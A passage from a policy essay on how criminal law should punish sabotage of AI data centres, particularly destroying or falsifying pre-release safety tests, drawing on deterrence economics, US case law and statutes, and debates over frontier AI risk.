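The doubt may spread to other companies that use the same test set or scoring software. They would have to check their own results, and a cautious regulator might discount all of those results for a while. It would be hard to estimate that loss or to say how far it extended.

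### When delay does harm or good

Repeating a test usually delays the release. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of teaching notes on the theory, shows that waiting for evidence is strictly better if the evidence is free and might change the decision. In practice, waiting is rarely free. If a repeat took so long that its total cost exceeded 58.4, the developer in the example would do better to abandon the model, so 58.4 is the most that destroying the test could cost.

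The harm done by a delay depends on whose interests are counted. If a model that helps hospitals find weaknesses in their software arrived late, patients would be exposed for longer. If the model helped criminals find the same weaknesses, a delay of a few weeks would give hospitals time to repair them. Many models could do both. A developer's estimate of its lost sales measures neither effect, and it includes some sales that a competitor would have made instead.

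An attacker could go further and claim that he did the public a favour. Suppose he believes the chance of a flaw is 50%, not 10%. On his figures, releasing the model after a pass is worth −12, because too many flawed models pass. Destroying the test makes the managers hold the model back, which saves the public 12. If a court measured loss by the effect on society, it would have to let him argue this, and the trial could turn into a debate about whether the developer should be building such models at all.

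A court has good reasons to refuse. The decision belonged to the managers and their regulators, and French judges repeatedly rejected similar arguments from people who had destroyed genetically modified crops. But the refusal shows that the calculation can't be neutral, because somebody has to decide whose probabilities and losses count. The attacker also couldn't use the argument to defend a false "safe" result, since that would put on the market a model that, by his own figures, has a 50% chance of a flaw.

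### What a court could establish

The cost of repeating the test is the easiest part to prove, because there will be bills, timesheets or quotations. A court can also find out whether the developer repeated the test and what it did with the model afterwards.

It is harder, but possible, to prove what the managers would have done with an honest result. Their emails, meeting minutes and published policies may show it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models. If a framework bars release at a certain score, a prosecutor has good evidence that the test mattered. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though, and the defence could look for occasions when the company had ignored its own rules.

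An expert could estimate the test's accuracy by running it on models in which engineers had planted flaws. The results would be useful but open to challenge, since a planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

A court could not reliably establish the chance of a rare and grave flaw, or the cost to the public if the flaw had caused a disaster. The 10% and the 1,000 affect the answer most, and on present evidence both would be guesses. A judge who wrote 86.4 million dollars into a judgment would give a false impression of precision.

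But the court may not need the amount. Managers who know they have lost a result can repeat the test or make the best choice on the evidence they have, whereas managers who believe a false result will act on it. If managers weigh the risks to the public sensibly, a false result is therefore at least as harmful, on average, as a lost one, whatever the probabilities. A legislature could use that ranking to grade the offences without calculating the harm from either.

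## Whether attacks on training, testing and customer services should be punished differently

If a false test result is at least as harmful on average as a lost one, a legislature has a reason to punish falsification more heavily than destruction. It could go further and make the penalty depend on what the computers were doing when they were attacked. France already grades penalties by function in this way for research crops.

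No published proposal appears to set different penalties for sabotaging AI computing depending on whether it is used for training, testing or customer services. American bills of 2026 mostly put duties on developers instead. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the office of Rep. Lieu, describes fines of up to $2 million a day for large developers that break the bill's rules, which include keeping the ability to stop their models. Developers that ignore an emergency shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, but neither fine would apply to people who attack developers.

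The argument for grading by function rests on five claims:

- Penalties should be heavier when the harm is greater.
- The harm from the same attack differs with what the computers were doing.
- The ordinary rules for counting loss miss much of that difference.
- A court can find out what the computers were doing.
- An offender can know it too.

The three days described earlier are a good test of these claims. The same man shuts down the cooling of the same hall each day, once while it is serving customers, once while it is training a model and once while it is running the last safety test before a release.

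### Harm and luck

Most legal systems accept that greater harm deserves a heavier penalty, even when luck decides how much harm occurs. Federal arson penalties, for example, rise if the fire happens to injure a firefighter. In *Dean v. United States* (2009), a bank robber's gun went off by accident and hit no one. The Supreme Court held that he still had to serve the ten-year minimum for firing a gun during the crime.

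But the robber knew he was carrying a gun, and anyone who carries a gun knows it may go off. The man who shuts down the cooling has no comparable warning that a safety test is running. He does the same thing with the same intention on all three days. The harm may justify a heavier penalty on the test day, but he is no more to blame unless he knew about the test or at least saw the risk.

### Function as a guide to harm

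Harm varies with the function attacked, but it also varies widely within each function. In the worked example of a possibly flawed model, an attack on the safety test caused a loss of 5 if the developer repeated the test, 58.4 if nobody could repeat it, and 86.4 if the saboteur rigged it to read "safe". The largest loss is 17 times the smallest.

The harm from interrupting customer services varies even more. Most people who use a chatbot would find losing it for an hour a nuisance, but it can be dangerous for a hospital to lose its patient records for that long. In June 2024 criminals locked the computers of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed thousands of appointments and operations. A year later, King's College Hospital's trust said that a long wait for a blood test result was one of the factors that contributed to a patient's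 death. A penalty scale that always ranked attacks on safety tests above attacks on customer services would treat the Synnovis attack as less serious than interrupting an AI laboratory's safety test of a new chatbot.

Supporters of grading by function could reply that a legislature can list hospital services separately. American law does something close to this, because interference with medical care makes intentional computer damage a felony even if the financial loss is small. Britain's section 3ZA covers serious disruption of health services. Both laws apply because of the danger to patients, whatever the servers were for. If legislators are going to sort functions by how dangerous an attack on them would be, they might as well grade penalties by danger directly.

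### Where the loss rules fall short

Ordinary loss rules mostly account for the different harms caused by attacks on training and customer services, but not for those caused by attacks on testing. American courts can already count the cost of repeating lost training, as well as refunds and lost sales caused by an interruption. The rules may even overstate the harm to the public from a ruined training run, since most of the money lost is the developer's own.

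The rules work poorly when an employee falsifies a test that is cheap to repeat. This supports a heavier penalty for ruining a test, but gives little reason to set a separate penalty level for each function.

A judge can already go above the recommended range, but no guideline specifies how much to add for a lost safety warning. Two judges could therefore impose very different sentences on the same facts.

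### Several jobs in one hall

Scheduling software records which job ran on which machine and when. If the suspect couldn't edit these records, investigators can usually work out which jobs were running in a data hall at a given time.

A data centre may be doing several things when it is attacked. Suppose that 900 of its 1,000 servers are answering customers, 60 are training a model and 40 are running a safety test. If the heavier penalty applies whenever any test is running, it will cover nearly every attack on a large developer, because large developers are usually testing something. If the penalty depends on what most of the servers are doing, it will rarely apply, because tests tend to be small. What the servers are used for can also change during the attack. A shutdown that interrupts customer services at noon may still be going on at midnight, when a test was due to start.

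A better rule would base the penalty on what the attack ruined. If the attack destroyed the only copy of a month's test results, the heavier penalty would apply even though 96% of the servers were doing something else. The heavier penalty would not apply if the test had finished and the results were safe elsewhere. This rule also works for tests that engineers run during training, when they score a checkpoint to decide whether to continue.

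Companies might still describe ordinary work as safety testing. They would gain little from a longer sentence for their attacker, but prosecutors would rely on them to explain what the machines were doing, and a company that has just lost a data hall is unlikely to understate the loss. The wording of the law could make this easy. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee defines an AI "security purpose" to include "identifying, evaluating, testing, analyzing, preventing, investigating, or mitigating" certain risks, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon. If a sentencing law borrowed that definition, teaching a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve gas would count as mitigation, and much of the ordinary training of a commercial model might qualify too.

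Legislators could require a written test plan that predates the attack and names the decision the result was meant to inform. An outside body could hold a copy to prevent anyone from writing the plan afterwards. This would exclude most work relabelled as testing, but it would disadvantage small laboratories that test carefully and keep poor records. It would also encourage defence lawyers to challenge the plan, much as the activists at Colmar challenged the permit for the vines.

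### What the attacker knew

Investigators can sometimes prove what an attacker knew about his target from the way he prepared. CBS News' *Ax-wielding man destroys $60M U.S. military plane in Ireland, prosecutors say* reports unproven allegations by US prosecutors that Daithi O'Corrain planned for months before he wrecked an American transport plane at Shannon Airport in April 2026. They say he researched how that type of aircraft is built, subscribed to an app that tracks military flights, and ordered capsules of gallium, which breaks down aluminium.

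Similar searches could show that someone knew he was breaking into an AI laboratory, but they would rarely show that he knew about a safety test. People can recognise a military plane from the airport fence, whereas they cannot tell from the road whether a server hall is training a model, testing one or serving customers.

The legislature therefore has to choose a mental element. If the prosecutor must prove that the attacker knew about the test, the heavier penalty will apply mainly to insiders. If recklessness is enough, the attacker must still have been aware of a risk that a test was running. Oddly, an activist who knows from reading about AI safety that laboratories test their models would then face a heavier penalty than a vandal who did the same thing but had never thought about testing.

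A third possibility is to require no knowledge of what the hall was running. Suppose a hall spends 5% of its time on safety tests, and the maximum sentence is ten years during a test and five years otherwise. An outsider who can't see the schedule faces an average maximum of 5.25 years. The legislature could threaten him just as much with a single maximum of five years and three months, which would avoid exposing one of two identical offenders to twice the other's maximum sentence. Different penalties can steer an attacker towards the less harmful target (marginal deterrence) only if he can tell the targets apart.

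The government could help him do so by publishing where and when developers run their tests. That would make the heavier penalty fairer but the tests much easier to attack. Less detailed disclosure carries less risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes H.R. 9183, a bill that would require operators of AI sites above 50 megawatts to send yearly environmental reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. The public could read them, except for confidential business information. The bill puts training, deployment and inference (running a finished model to answer users) under one definition, so a report wouldn't necessarily reveal which of these a site did, let alone when it ran a test.

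A penalty that applies only to people who already know about the test does not require a public list of tests. It would also reach the people with the clearest motive to falsify the results. An employee whose bonus depends on a launch may gain if a model wrongly passes, but someone who attacks AI companies because he thinks their models are dangerous has little reason to stop them from discovering the danger.

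### The dispute over frontier training

A legislature that made attacks on training a separate grade of offence would also have to decide whether training the most capable models, known as frontier training, is good for the public.

Some people regard a leading training cluster as a national asset, and think sabotaging one harms the whole country and deserves a heavier penalty than an attack on an online shop. A country with the best models may gain military and economic advantages that the developer never collects as revenue, so a court that counts only the developer's loss will undervalue a ruined training run. President Trump expressed a similar concern about data centres in November 2026 while urging the Senate to pass an energy bill, writing that "China will take any Data Center that we don't want", according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*.

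The size of that national loss is uncertain. If a second American developer is only a few weeks behind, the country may lose very little when the first is delayed. Giving training a special status would also meet opposition from people with more everyday worries. The Standard reports that anger over data centres and electricity prices helped the Democrats win the November elections.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks frontier training may kill everyone. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he argues that developers are on course to build machines far more intelligent than people without knowing how to control them. He wants an international treaty that would gather specialised AI chips into a limited number of supervised data centres and stop further increases in capability. If he is right, delaying a training run may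 be beneficial, and it would be a serious mistake for a statute to treat every run as a public good.

A Lawfare review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that its central thesis remains unproven because it depends on three open questions. The thesis may still be true. Nobody has proved that frontier training is safe either, and a criminal court is not equipped to decide the question.

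A statute can largely avoid the dispute by protecting a training cluster as property, just as arson law protects a casino and a bakery alike, regardless of which does more good. This isn't perfectly neutral, because a court that values computing at its rental price will impose longer sentences when investors are enthusiastic about AI and prices are high. But it keeps trials from becoming debates about whether the developer should have been training the model, and a new government with a different opinion of AI needn't rewrite the criminal law.

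Tests are less divisive. People who fear AI want to know which models are dangerous, and people who see it as a national asset want models that work. Although some who fear AI think that passing a test gives false comfort, and some who want faster development think tests cause delay, very few people on either side would openly defend falsifying a result.

### Why many who fear AI reject sabotage

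Someone who believes frontier training could kill everyone may seem to have a reason to sabotage it. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, an opinion piece about the attacks on Sam Altman's home, accuses the movement of producing political violence. Yudkowsky replies that private violence wouldn't prevent extinction.

He points out that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, can already sell more than it makes. If one AI company were ruined, its competitors would buy the chips and carry on. Someone would soon replace a researcher who stopped work. Shutting a data centre in one country protects nobody, because a machine more intelligent than people would be just as dangerous if someone built it in Iceland.

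Blocking one coal power station slightly reduces global warming, but Yudkowsky thinks closing 5% of AI research would only postpone everyone's death by a short time. The violence would also reduce public sympathy for the movement. He observes that some supporters of faster AI development taunt their opponents for not being violent, and infers that they expect to benefit if those opponents turn violent.

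He also distinguishes lawful from unlawful force. In a well-run state, force comes from a few known sources under rules that people can learn, so they can avoid it. He would accept an airstrike by governments on a data centre that defied the treaty, if diplomacy had failed and they had made the threat clear in advance. People can't predict a private truck bombing in the same way. An offender also can't predict a penalty that doubles because of a schedule he has never seen, so the same principle counts against some forms of grading by function.

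Readers who replied to the essay disputed several of these points. One argued that delay is valuable in itself, since closing a leading laboratory might allow more months for legislation or safety research. He was defending lawful local measures, but a saboteur could make the same argument. Another reader answered that political violence makes it harder to build the coalitions needed for a global agreement.

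The evidence on violent protest is also weaker than the essay suggests. Yudkowsky says that statistics favour non-violent movements. A reader who had reviewed the research was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work, but only 40% confident that it backfires. Someone else objected that scholars may be reluctant to publish findings in favour of violence, and that successful movements tend to play down the violence they used.

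One reader asked what people should do if the law refuses to act. The reply was that violent opponents would then have to overcome the armed forces of the United States and China, which would be harder than getting legislation passed. Another reader was uneasy that an argument about effectiveness seemed to leave open whether sabotage would be right if it worked. He added that Yudkowsky had rejected that reading on Twitter.

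### Four ways to write the law

A legislature that still wants to protect safety tests could do so in at least four ways.

| Design | What the prosecutor must prove | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate offence of attacking AI tests | An attack on test systems, and that the offender knew what they were | Insiders and well-informed intruders, whatever their method | A mistake about the function can lead to an acquittal |
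| Higher grade of an existing offence | The ordinary offence, plus the function and any required knowledge | Arson, damage or hacking that ruins a test | It punishes bad luck if knowledge isn't required, and misses most outsiders if it is |
| Aggravating factor | The ordinary offence, then the facts about the test at sentencing | Any attack that ruins a test, with more weight for worse cases | Judges may differ widely and can't exceed the existing maximum |
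| Offence of knowingly falsifying a safety test | That the offender knowingly made a result false, meaning someone to rely on it | A fail changed to a pass by an employee, an intruder or an executive | It misses fires and shutdowns, and lawyers will dispute which tests count |

The separate offence sends the clearest message but is the easiest to charge wrongly. A prosecutor can reduce that risk by charging ordinary damage as an alternative. If the attack is instead a higher grade of ordinary damage, the ordinary offence is already part of the case, so the court can still convict of it when the prosecutor fails to prove which function the computers served.

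A higher grade and an aggravating factor differ mainly in how they must be proved. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact, other than a previous conviction, that raises the maximum sentence. A judge can normally find facts that affect only the recommended range on the balance of probabilities. An aggravating factor is therefore easier to apply but has less effect on the sentence. It suits fires and shutdowns fairly well, because the judge can consider together whether the attacker knew about the test, whether the developer could repeat it and whether anyone relied on a false result.

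Falsification is different because the offender nearly always knows what he is changing. Section 1519, which Congress added to *Title 18* of the U.S. Code in 2002, is an obvious model. It applies to anyone who knowingly alters, destroys or falsifies a record, document or tangible object, intending to obstruct or influence an investigation or the "proper administration" of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

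Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, and its commentary, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that obstruction was the defendant's only purpose, or that he knew the matter was federal. An employee could therefore be guilty if he changed a score both to save his bonus and to mislead an inspector, but not if he thought only about his bonus.

The shutdown on the test day would probably fall outside section 1519. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court limited "tangible object" to things that people use to record or preserve information, which includes a disk of test results but not a cooling pump. The record must also actually change. In *United States v. Katakis* (2015), a man meant to delete emails, but prosecutors could prove only that he had moved them to the "deleted items" folder, and the Ninth Circuit upheld his acquittal. A saboteur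 who tried to overwrite a test log and failed might be acquitted for the same reason.

The biggest gap is in tests that involve no federal agency. Under Executive Order 14409, companies may choose to give the government a new model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a Senate bill, S.5061, would require them to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* describes another bill, which would provide $300 million over three years for a Commerce Department centre to evaluate frontier models. Either bill would make it easier to argue that a false score was meant to influence a federal matter. A false score that only the company's managers will see would still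 fall outside the section unless the employee had a federal inquiry in mind.

Environmental law offers a template for an offence that doesn't require an intention to mislead the government. The EPA's *Criminal Provisions of Water Pollution* lists an offence of knowingly falsifying or tampering with a monitoring device or method that the Clean Water Act requires. The offence carries up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and up to four years for a repeat offender. The EPA lists a similar offence under the Clean Air Act, also with a two-year maximum for a first conviction. Prosecutors don't have to prove pollution to establish the tampering offence, and a similar law for AI wouldn't require proof that the model was dangerous, which is often the hardest thing to establish. A separate Clean Water Act offence carries up to 15 years for violators who know they are putting someone in imminent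 danger of death or serious injury.

The first difficulty with the Clean Air Act offence is the word "required". The offence is in a part of the Act about power plants and factories. Sidley's *US EPA and DOJ Bring Criminal Prosecution for Tampering* (2018) describes how prosecutors began to use it against people who had interfered with vehicles' diagnostic systems. Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Emissions Tampering* (2025) argued for overturning such a conviction. The government had treated this kind of tampering as a civil matter for nearly three decades, and the law firm argued that an ambiguous criminal law should be read narrowly.

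An AI statute could run into the same dispute. Covering only legally required tests would leave out many voluntary ones, but covering anything a company calls a safety test would make relabelling a problem again. A compromise would be to cover any test whose result a company has promised in writing to use in deciding whether to release a model.

Existing offences can cover some rigged tests. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test ran. Bloomberg Law's *Criminal Liability Risk From Vehicle Diagnostic Issues* reports that the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and false statements, and paid a $2.8 billion penalty. A falsification offence for AI should cover a company's own executives as well as saboteurs, because a false pass endangers the public whether it comes from a resentful engineer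 or a manager trying to meet a launch date.

Such an offence could also apply to an evaluator who deliberately chooses easy questions, whom the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably doesn't cover. Sidley notes that prosecutors have used the Clean Air Act offence against plant owners who manipulated tests by not running them under normal operating conditions. But AI experts often disagree about what a normal test looks like, and a loosely worded offence could make an honest choice of questions look criminal. The prosecutor should therefore have to prove that the evaluator knew the result was misleading and meant someone to rely on it. This requirement would also protect engineers who insert false scores, with permission, to find out whether their colleagues notice.

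## How severe the penalty should be

A legislature that makes it an offence to falsify a safety test must also choose a maximum sentence. The best-known method starts from the harm the offence causes and adjusts for the chance that the offender escapes punishment.

### Becker's formula

The economist Gary Becker set out the method in 1968, in an essay reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). He assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time on something else. The state can deter crime by catching more offenders or punishing them more heavily, but both are expensive. The best policy minimises the total cost of the crimes, the police and courts, and the punishments. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, notes the uncomfortable implication that there is an "optimal amount of crime".

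If the state could catch every offender at no cost and punish them with fines, the fine should equal the harm done by one more offence. If it catches only some of them, and they respond only to the average penalty, the fine has to be larger:

penalty = harm ÷ chance of punishment

In the earlier example of a possibly dangerous model, destroying the safety test cost $5 million if the developer repeated the test, and rigging it to read "safe" cost $86.4 million. The chances of punishment below are invented, on the assumption that a fire is much easier to notice than an altered program. Becker also converts prison terms into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value the prisoner puts on his freedom. The last column is based on an assumed cost to the offender of $500,000 for each year in prison.

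| Act | Harm | Chance of punishment | Penalty | Equivalent in prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open destruction | $5 million | 80% | $6.25 million | 12.5 years |
| Falsification | $86.4 million | 20% | $432 million | 864 years |
| Falsification, with better detection | $86.4 million | 80% | $108 million | 216 years |

In this example, falsification does 17 times as much harm as destruction, but its penalty under the formula is 69 times as heavy. Few employees could pay even the smallest of these sums. A court can take at most $2 million from an engineer who owns that much, and a 20% chance of losing it is an average penalty of $400,000, less than half a per cent of the harm. Federal law also caps an individual's fine for a felony at $250,000 or twice the money gained or lost, whichever is higher.

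Prison can't make up the shortfall, because an offender wouldn't live long enough to serve the sentence required. The public also has to pay for a prisoner's guards, food and cell, whereas it receives the money from a fine. Becker therefore prefers fines where offenders can pay them.

But a penalty that matches the harm may be far larger than deterrence requires. Becker's formula lets an offence go ahead if the offender gains more than everyone else loses. His colleague George Stigler doubted that society wants this, and in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) he asked what evidence there is that anyone values an arsonist's satisfaction. If the aim is to stop people from falsifying tests, the penalty multiplied by the chance of punishment only has to exceed what they expect to gain. An employee who would earn a $50,000 bonus and sees a 20% chance of punishment should be deterred by any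 penalty above $250,000, or six months in prison at the assumed rate. If he thinks the chance is 1%, the sentence would have to exceed ten years.

### A reason to choose the less harmful act

Stigler also explained why the heaviest penalty isn't always the safest. If a thief would lose a hand for taking five dollars, he might as well take $5,000. Marginal deterrence means making penalties rise with the harm done, so that an offender always has a reason to choose the less harmful act.

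Under a law like H.R. 3278, with its range of 30 years to life, an intruder who disables an empty server hall already faces prison for most of his remaining life. The law therefore gives him almost no reason to avoid a hall with technicians inside. A judge could still impose life instead of 30 years, but the difference would matter little to a 50-year-old.

A flat penalty can also steer people towards falsification. If destroying a test and falsifying one both carry ten years, the chances in the table give an average sentence of eight years for destruction and two for falsification, so an employee who wants to get rid of a bad result does better to falsify it. The state would have to raise the sentence for falsification to 40 years to make the averages equal. It could instead cut the sentence for destruction to 2.5 years, though that might be too lenient on the arsonist, or try to detect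 more falsified tests.

Very long sentences may also fail to increase the average punishment because, as Becker notes, judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high. If raising the sentence from ten years to 40 cut the chance of punishment from 20% to 5%, the average sentence would still be two years, counting offenders who go unpunished.

Stepped penalties can also encourage offenders to undo the damage. In the example, falsification costs $86.4 million only if the managers rely on the result. If the employee confesses in time for them to repeat the test, the cost falls to about $5 million. The public would therefore benefit greatly from a large, guaranteed reduction in the penalty for confessing before release, which would give a frightened employee a reason to come forward.

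### What research on deterrence has found

Offenders seem to react much more to doubling the chance of punishment than to doubling the sentence, though Becker's formula treats the two as equivalent. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviews the evidence and singles out five studies of the threat of prison as convincing.

| Threat | How researchers tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short prison terms for not paying court fines | Randomised trial | Large increase in payment |
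| 25 years or more for a third serious felony in California | Compared people with two such convictions with people tried twice but convicted once | About 20% fewer arrests |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia | Compared adults with juveniles, and Richmond with similar cities | No apparent effect |
| Adult courts from the age of 18 in Florida | Looked for a sudden drop in offending at 18 | Tiny drop, not statistically significant |
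| Adult courts, in a national survey of young men | Compared their answers before and after they came of age | They thought jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points likelier, but there was no convincing change in behaviour |

The fines trial shows that a short sentence can work if it is nearly certain. The Californian threat had some effect, but the researchers estimated that 25 years of imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented. Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence can deter people, while lengthening a long one achieves little or nothing. For falsified safety tests, the recommended range in the $8,000 example was only six to 12 months, so a moderate increase from there has a better chance of deterring people than an increase from ten years to 30.

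The evidence on arrest is stronger. In a randomised experiment in high-crime areas, doubling police patrols reduced calls about crime by 6% to 13%. Nagin thinks patrols work mainly by discouraging people before they act, and he found little sign that better detective work raises the risk of arrest. People can also lose their jobs and friends because of an arrest, whatever the court decides later.

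Other reviews mostly agree, though they aren't fully independent. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) takes its information from an earlier essay by Nagin. Durlauf and Nagin suggest that moving money from prisons to policing could reduce crime, but call their conclusions tentative.

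Applying this to AI sabotage takes some guesswork, because most of the studies concern street crime, and police patrols won't deter an engineer at his desk. After German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected, and falsifying a score is more like fraud. The finding that people respond to a risk they can see probably transfers best. In an office, that risk comes from colleagues and records rather than police.

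### Prosecutions for attacks on infrastructure

*From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism* (Humpal, 2026) counted 194 extremist attacks and plots against American infrastructure and related businesses between 1970 and mid-2025. Environmental and animal-rights activists were responsible for 142 of them. Their total per decade fell from 60 in the 1990s to 45 in the 2000s and ten in the 2010s.

Attacks fell sharply after 2005, while the FBI's Operation Backfire was breaking up the main group. Investigators solved more than 40 crimes, and courts imposed sentences of up to 13 years. Congress didn't pass the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act until 2006, so the arrests explain the start of the fall better than the new penalties do. This explanation is uncertain because prosecutors had already begun to use heavier terrorism charges after 2001. The arrests also put the most active saboteurs in prison,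 which would have reduced attacks even if they deterred nobody else.

By contrast, attacks and plots by far-right extremists rose from 14 in the 2010s to 31 between 2020 and mid-2025, although some recent offenders received sentences of up to 20 years. The rise doesn't prove that long sentences fail, since there might have been more plots without them. But some attackers have escaped punishment. The 2013 rifle attack on the Metcalf substation in California remains unsolved. As of March 2026, the police had not caught whoever shot at substations in Moore County, North Carolina, in 2022 and cut off power to about 45,000 customers.

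The chance of punishment in Becker's formula can't be calculated from prosecution records. Krill and Clifford (2022), in *Mayhem, Murder, and Misdirection*, found that 35 of 94 people charged in federal courts with planning extremist attacks had chosen critical infrastructure as a target, but nobody knows how many planners the authorities missed. There isn't even a comparable list of prosecutions for silent corruption of AI systems.

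Some practitioners still want higher penalties. *Protecting Critical Infrastructure Through Prosecution* (2025), published by the non-profit Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology, argues that serious cases are harder to investigate and prosecute because there is no comprehensive federal crime of targeting critical infrastructure. It recommends heavier penalties for attacks on sectors such as healthcare and energy, and training for judges, partly through CISA, the federal infrastructure security agency. Spencer Fisher and Terence Check wrote the paper, and Lawfare lists Check as an associate chief counsel at CISA. They therefore know the cases well, but Check's agency would gain a role from the proposal. They also want agencies to share more data on how law enforcement responds to these attacks, which suggests that the case for heavier penalties is based more on experience than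 on data.

A similar dispute concerns domestic terrorism. Advocates of a new offence say that gaps in the law lead to unjustified differences between sentences for domestic and international terrorism (Jensen and Akers, *Prosecuting Terror in the Homeland*, 2024). Critics reply that prosecutors already have enough offences to choose from.

### What different offenders respond to

A resentful insider usually has a career to lose. Stigler distinguishes offences committed for income from offences that are a kind of consumption, and revenge on an employer is the second kind. An insider like Davis Lu, who planted a kill switch at his company, gains nothing that a fine could take away. He may care a great deal about whether colleagues will trace the damage to him, because dismissal and arrest would end his career before he was sentenced. Some insiders act in a rage and don't think that far ahead.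 Becker's analysis favours lighter penalties for impulsive offenders, since a long sentence costs the public money and deters few of them. Promptly removing a dismissed employee's access and searching for programs he left behind would prevent more sabotage.

An ideologically driven attacker may accept prison or even want a trial, as the activists at Colmar did. Lubrano notes that Daniel Moreno-Gama, accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home, reportedly took inspiration from Luigi Mangione, whose arrest for murder had made him famous. Such people may care less about the sentence than about whether the attack would achieve anything, so a company that can move its work elsewhere within an hour is a less attractive target. Stepped penalties could still influence some of them. Humpal notes that environmental saboteurs generally struck when buildings were unoccupied, and the law should reinforce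 that restraint. Far-right attackers who hope to bring about social collapse have shown less concern for casualties.

An extortionist wants money and comes closest to Becker's calculating offender. He might threaten to erase a developer's checkpoints unless it pays $10 million, believing that he has a 30% chance of being paid and a 10% chance of a punishment as bad for him as losing $5 million. His expected gain is $3 million and his expected loss is $500,000, which leaves an expected profit of $2.5 million. Doubling the sentence would still leave him $2 million. If the developer instead keeps safe copies and the chance of payment falls to 5%, his expected profit falls to zero. Copies don't help if he threatens to publish a secret test set, and the threat of prison does little to deter him if no court can reach him.

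### What the offender deserves

Even if a 40-year sentence would deter falsification, an employee could fairly object to serving it. The formula multiplies his penalty by five because only one falsifier in five is punished, so in effect he also serves the terms of the four who escaped, who may have done exactly what he did. Becker acknowledges that society might count this inequality as a harm in itself, and giving that harm enough weight would change his result.

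Under retribution, the idea that offenders should receive what they deserve, the sentence depends on the harm and the offender's guilt, not on how well other people hide their crimes. It also has to be in proportion to sentences for other offences, so a person who changes a score without meaning to hurt anyone shouldn't spend longer in prison than many killers do.

The law enforces this limit unevenly. Article 49 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that penalties must not be disproportionate to the offence. The US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual" punishments, but in *Ewing v. California* (2003) the Supreme Court upheld a sentence of 25 years to life for a repeat offender who had stolen three golf clubs. The Court has been stricter about money, and in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998) it refused to let the government keep all of the $357,144 that a traveller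 had failed to declare when leaving the country. American legislators therefore can't rely on the courts to strike down an excessive prison term.

Retribution can also justify a longer sentence than deterrence requires. An employee who hides a dangerous result to get a bonus has knowingly put strangers at risk, and six months seems too little, even if it would have deterred him. Nagin accepts that lengthy sentences have to be justified by retribution, because the evidence on deterrence doesn't support them. But retribution doesn't determine an exact sentence either. People who agree that falsification deserves more than a few months and much less than 40 years may still disagree about whether it deserves three years or ten.

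### Records, spare copies and longer sentences

Spending on protection can be compared with the likely effect of a longer sentence. Assume that a developer faces a 1% chance each year that somebody rigs a test, which would cost it $86.4 million. Its average loss is then $864,000 a year. Suppose that keeping the model's original answers, and storing tamper-evident records where staff can't change them, would reveal 80% of falsified results before release. In those cases, the developer would repeat the test for $5 million instead of releasing the model on the basis of a false result. The records would save about $650,000 a year on average.

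A longer sentence would have to prevent three-quarters of the offences to save as much. If it reduced offences by about 20%, as California's threat of 25 years or more did, it would save about $173,000. The 1% and the 80% are guesses, but the comparison doesn't depend on the 1%, because changing it alters both savings in proportion.

Longer sentences cost the state little when convictions are rare. Imprisoning one saboteur for ten more years costs little compared with a training cluster. The developer, however, has to pay for its records every year, whether or not anyone attacks. Stigler observes that owners of large properties already do much of their own policing, which seems reasonable for a company with thousands of expensive chips. But as with backups, a regulator may have to require records that mainly protect the public.

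Random checks are a cheaper first step. If an independent team rescored one result in five, an employee who falsified a single score would have a 20% chance of being caught. By Stigler's formula for repeated offences, that chance rises to 67% for five falsified scores and 89% for ten.

Staff also need to know that the checks exist. Taquechel and Lewis, in *How to Quantify Deterrence and Reduce Critical Infrastructure Risk*, use game theory to estimate how security spending lowers an attacker's expected gain, and find that openness about security works better than secrecy under certain conditions. This finding comes from a model, but it fits the evidence on visible risk. A developer could announce that it rescores randomly chosen results without revealing which ones.

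Records from other businesses can also help investigators. *Critical infrastructure attacks, criminal law*, an article from the Texas prosecutors' association (TDCAA), reports numerous arrests after investigators compared an online database of metal sales with evidence from sites where fibre-optic cables had been cut. Texas also made some of these attacks felonies, where prosecutors had often charged misdemeanours based on the value of the damage. Because Texas did both, a later fall in attacks wouldn't show whether the investigations or the heavier charges had worked.

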